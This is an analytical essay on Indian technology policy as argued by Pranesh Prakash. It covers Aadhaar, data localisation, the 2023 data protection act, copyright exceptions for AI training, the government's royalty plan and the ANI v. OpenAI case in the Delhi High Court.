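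Two weeks later Ravi Shankar Prasad, then IT minister, defended the system as "safe and secure" in *Winning with Aadhaar* (Prasad, 2017) and reported that the number of cards had reached 1.13 billion. That figure shows how widely the government had extended Aadhaar, but it is poor evidence of security, especially when hundreds of government programmes required people to have an Aadhaar number.

The government had also argued in the Supreme Court that Indians have no fundamental right to privacy. The court ruled against the government in August 2017, and in 2018 it held that private companies could not use Aadhaar data to establish someone's identity. That dealt with much of the problem in the OnGrid advertisement. But The Wire's *Govt's Plan to Let Private Companies Access Aadhaar Data* reports that the government later proposed letting companies use the data again where this would promote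 "ease of living". The former Supreme Court judge B.N. Srikrishna and a co-author called the proposal "pregnant with potential for mischief" because it did not define "ease of living".

### Data localisation and the 2023 act

Prakash had earlier disagreed with Srikrishna about data localisation, the requirement that companies store data on servers in India. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave payment companies six months to move their payment data to India and keep it only there. A government committee under Srikrishna then proposed requiring companies to keep at least one copy of all personal data in India and allowing the government to forbid them to send "critical" data abroad, as reported in Firstpost's *Sundar Pichai's letter to RS Prasad hints why data localisation isn't feasible*.

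Writing in Bloomberg Quint (2018) that October, Prakash took the official reasons one at a time. The central bank wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to payment data. He replied that a law which can make a company store data in India can also make it hand over data stored elsewhere. The ultimate penalty, exclusion from the Indian market, would be the same. The Srikrishna committee had given four reasons, and he called three of them "risible":

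- The committee expected local data to help India's AI industry. Prakash replied that copies of data do not create experts or computing infrastructure, and that the United States led the world in AI without localisation.
- It hoped to prevent foreign surveillance. But companies could still keep most of the data abroad as well, and leaked slides showed that America's National Security Agency had collected 12.6 billion phone and internet records from India in one month.
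- It wanted to rely less on undersea cables. Data would still have to cross them whenever a company processed it abroad.

He took the remaining reason, law enforcement, more seriously. Indian police often had to request data through mutual legal assistance treaties, under which one government asks another for evidence, and he agreed that this was too slow for modern investigations. He wanted India to negotiate faster access under the CLOUD Act, an American law of March 2018 that helps foreign agencies that pass certain rule-of-law checks obtain data held in the United States. Since localisation achieved so little else and India's privacy laws were weak, he concluded that the policies could "only be seen" as part of an attempt to expand government surveillance and make it easier.

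Most of these replies are convincing. An Indian start-up gains nothing from a local copy of Facebook's data that it has no right to open. But the evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion about the government's motive. Prakash listed the Indian companies Airtel and Reliance among the supporters of localisation, and such companies can benefit from rules that raise their foreign rivals' costs. The Leap Blog's *Data localisation in India* (2019) describes another motive, a fear of "data colonisation" by multinational companies. The CLOUD Act might not have solved the problem, because India could have failed the Act's checks due to the weak safeguards against surveillance that Prakash criticised.

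The government gradually gave up the general rule. By October 2019 it reportedly wanted to weaken the committee's localisation provisions (Burman 2019, *Lost in the Data Localization Debate*). It withdrew its first data protection bill in August 2022, and Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The act lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country. It also lets the government exempt state agencies on grounds such as security and public order, so it did much less to address Prakash's concern that Indians lacked protection from surveillance by their own government.

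Prakash does not appear to have published a view on the 2023 act. The India country report in LIRNEasia's *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia* (2026) examines the act in depth, but LIRNEasia's announcement does not say who wrote the report, so it is not evidence of his views.

### The LIRNEasia study

That country report is part of D4D Asia, the data governance project that Prakash helps lead. LIRNEasia released the draft regional findings, *Harnessing Data for Democratic Development in South and Southeast Asia*, in August 2025. They cover India, Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand, and the project also looked at South Korea.

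The researchers examined dozens of laws and policies and how governments make them. In slides on the project, Hayat (2025) sorts them by their effect on citizens' access to information. Open data, open technical standards and right to information laws increase access, while data protection, localisation and copyright reduce it. This grouping is useful because a measure that serves one goal can harm another. India's 2023 data protection act, for instance, made it easier for officials to refuse requests for information about a named person.

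BIIA's *Data governance protects basic rights, enhances transparency, promotes inclusion*, a repost of a Manila Times article, says all the countries have laws that give the public a right to information held by the state. Hayat's slides are more critical. They describe India's information law as a good example that has gone "downhill", and conclude that none of the countries balances data protection well against research, free speech and innovation. They also say that legal access to data usually matters more than where a company stores it, which was Prakash's answer to the central bank in 2018.

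The slides list India, Thailand and the Philippines as having the most harmful localisation rules, but the Manila Times article reports that the Philippines has no localisation law. The newspaper may be wrong, since it also suggests that the country lacks a comprehensive data protection law, and the Philippines has had one since 2012.

The project's recommendations include simpler laws that governments have the capacity to enforce, independent oversight, and public consultation before a bill reaches parliament. The slides warn against copying the European Union because its rules often do not suit developing countries. They conclude that there are no "right solutions", only trade-offs, which governments, companies and civil society should discuss openly.

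Muhammad Aslam Hayat, Prakash's colleague at LIRNEasia, presented this to South Asian telecoms regulators in Islamabad in November 2025, and it is close to what Prakash asked for in 2018. India's record on this point is mixed. The government published a draft of its data protection bill for comment in November 2022, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023). But both houses passed the final version within about a week of its introduction, according to JURIST's *India's Data Protection Act Is More About the Processing of Personal Data* (2023), which left Parliament little time to discuss trade-offs.

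## Copyright and AI training data

The LIRNEasia researchers counted copyright among the laws that reduce access to information. Prakash used their findings as part of the evidence for *India's moment to restore balance to copyright* (2026), which The Hindu published on 19 February, during an international AI summit in New Delhi. He argued that copyright has grown beyond its purpose, and that developers should be able to train AI models on copyrighted works without asking permission.

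### Blind readers and the growth of copyright

Prakash began with the example of a former colleague, Nirmita, who is visually impaired. Copyright law prevented her from buying American books in DAISY, a format designed for people with disabilities, though he could buy any American book he liked. CIS spent years campaigning with disability groups for what became the Marrakesh Treaty. The treaty lets accessible copies cross borders and provides for national exceptions that let visually impaired people convert a book themselves if the publisher offers no accessible version. According to Prakash, publishers and film studios fought it because they would not accept any exception to copyright. India's parliament had passed its own exception for people with disabilities in 2012. In *Analysis of the Copyright (Amendment) Bill 2012*, Prakash (2012) called that exception "excellent" but thought some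 other changes in the bill regressive.

The story is good evidence that copyright owners will oppose an exception that costs them very little. It is less useful for judging an exception for AI training. Publishers were not selling accessible editions, so they had few sales to lose, but a newspaper can sell an AI company a licence and would lose that income under a free exception.

Prakash compared modern copyright with Britain's Statute of Anne of 1710, widely seen as the first copyright law. It gave authors 14 years of protection, renewable once, but only if they registered the book and deposited copies for libraries and universities. Protection now begins automatically when somebody creates a work, and in India, he wrote, it lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.

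The Indian term is life plus 60 years for most works, a figure ThePrint also gives, while 70 is the usual figure in the European Union and the United States. The mistake makes little difference to his argument. If someone writes an Instagram post at 20 and dies at 80, Indian copyright in it lasts 120 years instead of 130, compared with at most 28 under the 1710 law. His remark that such posts have protection "for centuries" is an exaggeration with either figure.

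For AI training, automatic protection matters more than the length of the term. Most text on the web is less than 28 years old, so the 1710 term would still cover it, but hardly anyone would have registered a forum post. Prakash wanted copyright to return "to its roots" but did not propose bringing registration back. That would be difficult because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids its members to require registration for foreign works, a problem that an exception for training avoids.

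### The seven countries

Prakash reported that web search engines and AI training were both illegal in four of the seven countries LIRNEasia studied. A search engine has to copy as much of the web as it can before anyone can search it, and AI developers also copy large amounts of text. Copyright law prohibits such copying unless the owner agrees or an exception applies.

Prakash sorted the countries by their copyright exceptions. The Philippines and Sri Lanka have flexible fair use, while India has a specific exception from 2012 for some kinds of electronic storage. He did not name the four countries without a suitable exception, but the other countries in the study were Indonesia, Nepal, Pakistan and Thailand.

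Prakash cited no court ruling against a search engine in any of the four countries, where people use Google every day. The legal risk probably falls mainly on local companies, since a start-up with servers in Jakarta is easier to sue than a company that copies the web from abroad. In the Philippines and Sri Lanka, courts decide fair use case by case, so a developer can raise it as a defence but may not win.

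India is the hardest of the seven to place. Its 2012 exception covers "transient or incidental storage" for the purpose of "providing electronic links, access or integration". That describes a search engine reasonably well, because the engine copies a page to send people to it. A developer training a model copies the page to adjust the model's parameters, and the finished model need not link to anything. Developers also tend to keep and reuse their datasets, so the storage is hard to call transient, and copying is too central to training to be incidental. A lawyer could try to argue that "integration" covers a model that absorbs patterns from a text, but the word appears in a list about connecting people to content.

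Prakash seems to have seen the difficulty, because he counted India among the countries with an exception but wrote later in the article that the lack of a broader one had created "a pall of legal uncertainty" over training data. By his account, then, India allows search engines, but whether it allows AI training is unclear.

### Works as data

Prakash's main argument for allowing training was that machines do not use works as people do. A person reads a poem for its ideas or beauty, while a program processes the words as "'data' for statistical purposes". He thought copyright was never meant to cover such uses. Japan's law makes a similar distinction by exempting uses that do not involve "enjoying the ideas or emotions expressed in a work". He also pointed to text and data mining exceptions in Singapore and the European Union, and said Hong Kong and South Korea were preparing their own.

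Some of these laws are narrower than his description suggests. The EU lets copyright owners opt out of commercial mining, and Japan's exception does not apply where a use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

The distinction between reading and data analysis works well for a program that counts how often newspapers mention floods, because nobody would read the count instead of the newspaper. It works less well for a chatbot, because although nobody reads the copy of an article that a developer makes for training, the developer makes it to sell a service that writes text for people to read, and some of them may then stop reading the newspaper.

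Prakash treated competition from AI-made work as a separate issue. Copyright is about encouraging creativity, he wrote, "not about protecting jobs", and artists have always learned by studying and imitating others. Technology has reduced the number of typesetters, telegraphists and lift operators but has also created new jobs. Photography reduced demand for portrait painters and made new kinds of art possible. He admitted that nobody knows what generative AI will do. In 2018 he listed joblessness among the harms needing immediate discussion, and in 2026 he still thought governments might have to respond to it, though not through copyright.

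But copyright encourages creativity largely by helping people earn money from it. If illustrators lose commissions to a model trained on their drawings, fewer people may take up illustration, which would mean a loss of creativity as well as jobs. The comparison with photography also leaves out that AI developers need other people's pictures to build an image generator, whereas inventors could build a camera without copying thousands of portraits. This gives illustrators a claim to payment that telegraphists never had, though it does not show how large the payment should be.

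Prakash made four main proposals:

- India should adopt a broad text and data mining exception.
- It should also adopt a general, open-ended exception like those in Singapore and the United States, so that Parliament need not amend the law for each new technology.
- Governments should compile high-quality local datasets and protect them from copyright claims, at least when developers use them to train open-source models.
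- If artists need more help, the state could give larger arts grants or strengthen cooperatives, possibly with taxes on large AI companies.

He justified the third proposal by saying that open models add to what everyone can use. But the limit to open-source training might not hold for long, because a large company can often build a commercial product on a freely released model. The writers whose work went into the dataset would receive nothing from either the model or the product.

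### The government's royalty plan

Two months earlier, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which oversees India's Copyright Office, had published a very different plan in its expert committee's working paper, *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025). The department took comments until 6 February, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026). Prakash's article appeared 13 days later and did not mention the plan, and he does not appear to have published a response to it.

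Under the plan, AI developers would automatically receive a licence to train on any copyrighted work they had accessed lawfully, and copyright owners could not refuse. In return, developers would pay a percentage of their revenue from AI systems trained on such works to a central non-profit. Its members would be copyright societies and similar bodies, one for each class of work. These member bodies would distribute the money to creators, including non-members who had registered their works. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it.

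The committee argued that a free exception would leave human creators "powerless to seek compensation" when companies trained commercial models on their work. It thought an exception especially unwise for a country with India's cultural heritage and growing content industry. It also worried that start-ups, unlike a company such as Google, couldn't afford to negotiate with thousands of publishers. A single licence would give both the same material on the same terms.

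This would meet much of Prakash's concern about access, because no publisher could keep its work out of a training set. Developers would lose only the right to use it for free. If the royalty depended entirely on revenue, a group that gave its model away might owe nothing, so the plan could be fairly favourable to the open-source developers he most wanted to help.

The scheme's weak point is how little creators might receive. If the rate were 1% and developers earned $1 billion from the models it covered, the fund would collect $10 million. Divided among ten million registered works, that would average a dollar per work before administrative costs. Someone would also have to decide whether a novel deserved more than a recipe, and it is hard to measure how much either contributed to a model.

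Prakash's suggested tax would take money from the same companies. The legal scholar Arul George Scaria (2026) asked in the title of *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright* whether the DPIIT plan amounted to a tax. The main difference is who gets paid. Grants could go to new artists in useful amounts, instead of being split into tiny payments to everyone who had ever registered a work. But officials would probably influence who received them, and a cartoonist who mocks ministers might reasonably prefer a small royalty guaranteed by law.

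### An exception with an opt-out

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's trade association, had representatives on the committee and dissented from its plan. It wanted an exception for commercial and non-commercial mining, provided the developer had lawful access to the work. Under its proposal, owners of freely available web pages could opt out through a notice that software can read, and owners of material behind a paywall or login could do so by contract. This was a compromise between the positions of the technology and content industries. Most of the technology companies and groups the committee consulted wanted an exception with no opt-out, while everyone it heard from in the content industry wanted voluntary licensing, which lets an owner refuse or set a price.

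The committee rejected the compromise because small creators might not know they could opt out, and would struggle to find out whether a developer had ignored them. Copies of their work might also circulate without the opt-out notice. Requiring developers to disclose everything they train on would help, but the committee thought this could be too burdensome. It also feared that widespread opt-outs would make training data less representative. These problems could occur together if large newspapers withdrew their archives while small creators never heard of the option.

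An opt-out would still let owners who dislike AI refuse to let their work be used, which the royalty plan does not allow. Prakash did not say whether his "broad" exception should include an opt-out.

The committee left several related questions, including who owns AI-generated work and who is liable when it infringes copyright, for a second paper due by February 2026. In October, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared it.

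### ANI v. OpenAI

An Indian court considered the use of copyrighted work to train AI before Parliament did. Asian News International (ANI), an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 for using its articles to train and run ChatGPT. ANI asked for an interim injunction to stop OpenAI from using the articles while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused the request on 24 July 2026.

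The Canadian legal scholar Michael Geist explains the reasoning in *From CCH to ChatGPT*. OpenAI acknowledged that training involved storing ANI's articles at least temporarily. Bansal held that the law does not distinguish between temporary and permanent copies, so OpenAI needed an exception. He found one in Section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which allows fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". Bansal did not base his decision on the 2012 storage exception that Prakash had cited.

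To decide whether the dealing was fair, Bansal asked whether OpenAI had used the articles only for training, whether this competed with ANI or harmed its legitimate commercial interests, and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. He answered all three questions in OpenAI's favour. On the second, ANI had offered no evidence that it had lost subscribers or revenue.

ANI's complaint about ChatGPT's answers also failed. Bansal compared the answers with ANI's complete articles and found no substantial copying. He thought the examples probably came from ChatGPT looking up current articles (retrieval) rather than from memorised training data. ANI had not made retrieval part of its case.

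In *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, Thyagarajan quotes the judge, Bansal, as saying that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if training required licences from many sources. Bansal added that an injunction would harm models under development in India and the millions of Indians who use ChatGPT, often without paying. His point about cost is persuasive against requiring separate negotiations with every publisher, but much less so against the DPIIT plan, which would replace those negotiations with one licence.

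ANI's best argument rests on the wording of India's fair dealing exception, which lists the permitted purposes. ANI argues that one of them, "private or personal use, including research", does not permit commercial exploitation at scale. The word "including" suggests that research counts only if it is a kind of private or personal use, and training a product for hundreds of millions of people is hard to describe that way.

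Bansal relied on CCH, a 2004 decision in which Canada's Supreme Court said that courts should not read fair dealing restrictively and that it could cover lawyers' research for profit. But Canadian law lists research as a separate purpose, so the court did not have to fit it inside "private or personal use". A lawyer copying a few judgments for a client also copies much less than a company copying a news agency's archive.

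The ruling is interim. At this stage, a judge considers whether the claimant's case looks strong enough on first examination to justify an order before trial, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. According to a summary by the legal directory Chambers, the legality of training on copyrighted works remains open for the trial. ANI could still produce evidence at trial that it has lost customers because of ChatGPT. The Hindustan Times opinion article *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers against misreading the order.

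The result and much of the judge's concern for the public support Prakash, but the reasoning is quite different from his. Prakash thought copyright should not cover mechanical uses at all. Bansal held that copyright does cover copying for training, even if the copy is temporary, but that on the facts before him the copying was a fair use of the articles. A developer whose model took readers away from a news agency could lose under the same test. Prakash's approach would leave the agency's losses to be dealt with through taxes and grants.

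If Bansal's reading is upheld, it also weakens the claim that India needs a new exception. Prakash had written that without an open-ended exception, copyright law would "always hamper" technology in India, but Bansal has since found considerable flexibility in the existing list of exceptions. Still, a start-up would be unwise to build a business on a provisional ruling about one company and one news agency, so Parliament has good reason to settle the question.

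### The appeals

ANI appealed to a bench of two judges. On 15 September, the judges asked OpenAI to respond and listed the case for 5 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026).

OpenAI has challenged part of the ruling too, although it won. Bansal had held that Indian copyright law applied because OpenAI accessed ANI's content from India. In a filing of 21 November, the company replied that merely accessing content does not breach copyright and that Indian law does not cover training on servers abroad. ANI says the training begins when OpenAI takes articles from its website in India, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. (Reuters owns 26% of ANI but says it is not involved in the agency's business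 practices or operations.)

If OpenAI wins on this point, Indian publishers may be unable to sue in India over training that takes place abroad, whatever the judges decide about fair dealing. Companies that train their models in India would still have to obey Indian copyright law, so the kind of exception Prakash wants would matter most to them. Their foreign competitors could avoid the law by keeping their servers elsewhere. To collect money from OpenAI under the royalty plan, Parliament would probably have to base the payment on what the company earns in India, regardless of where it trains its models.
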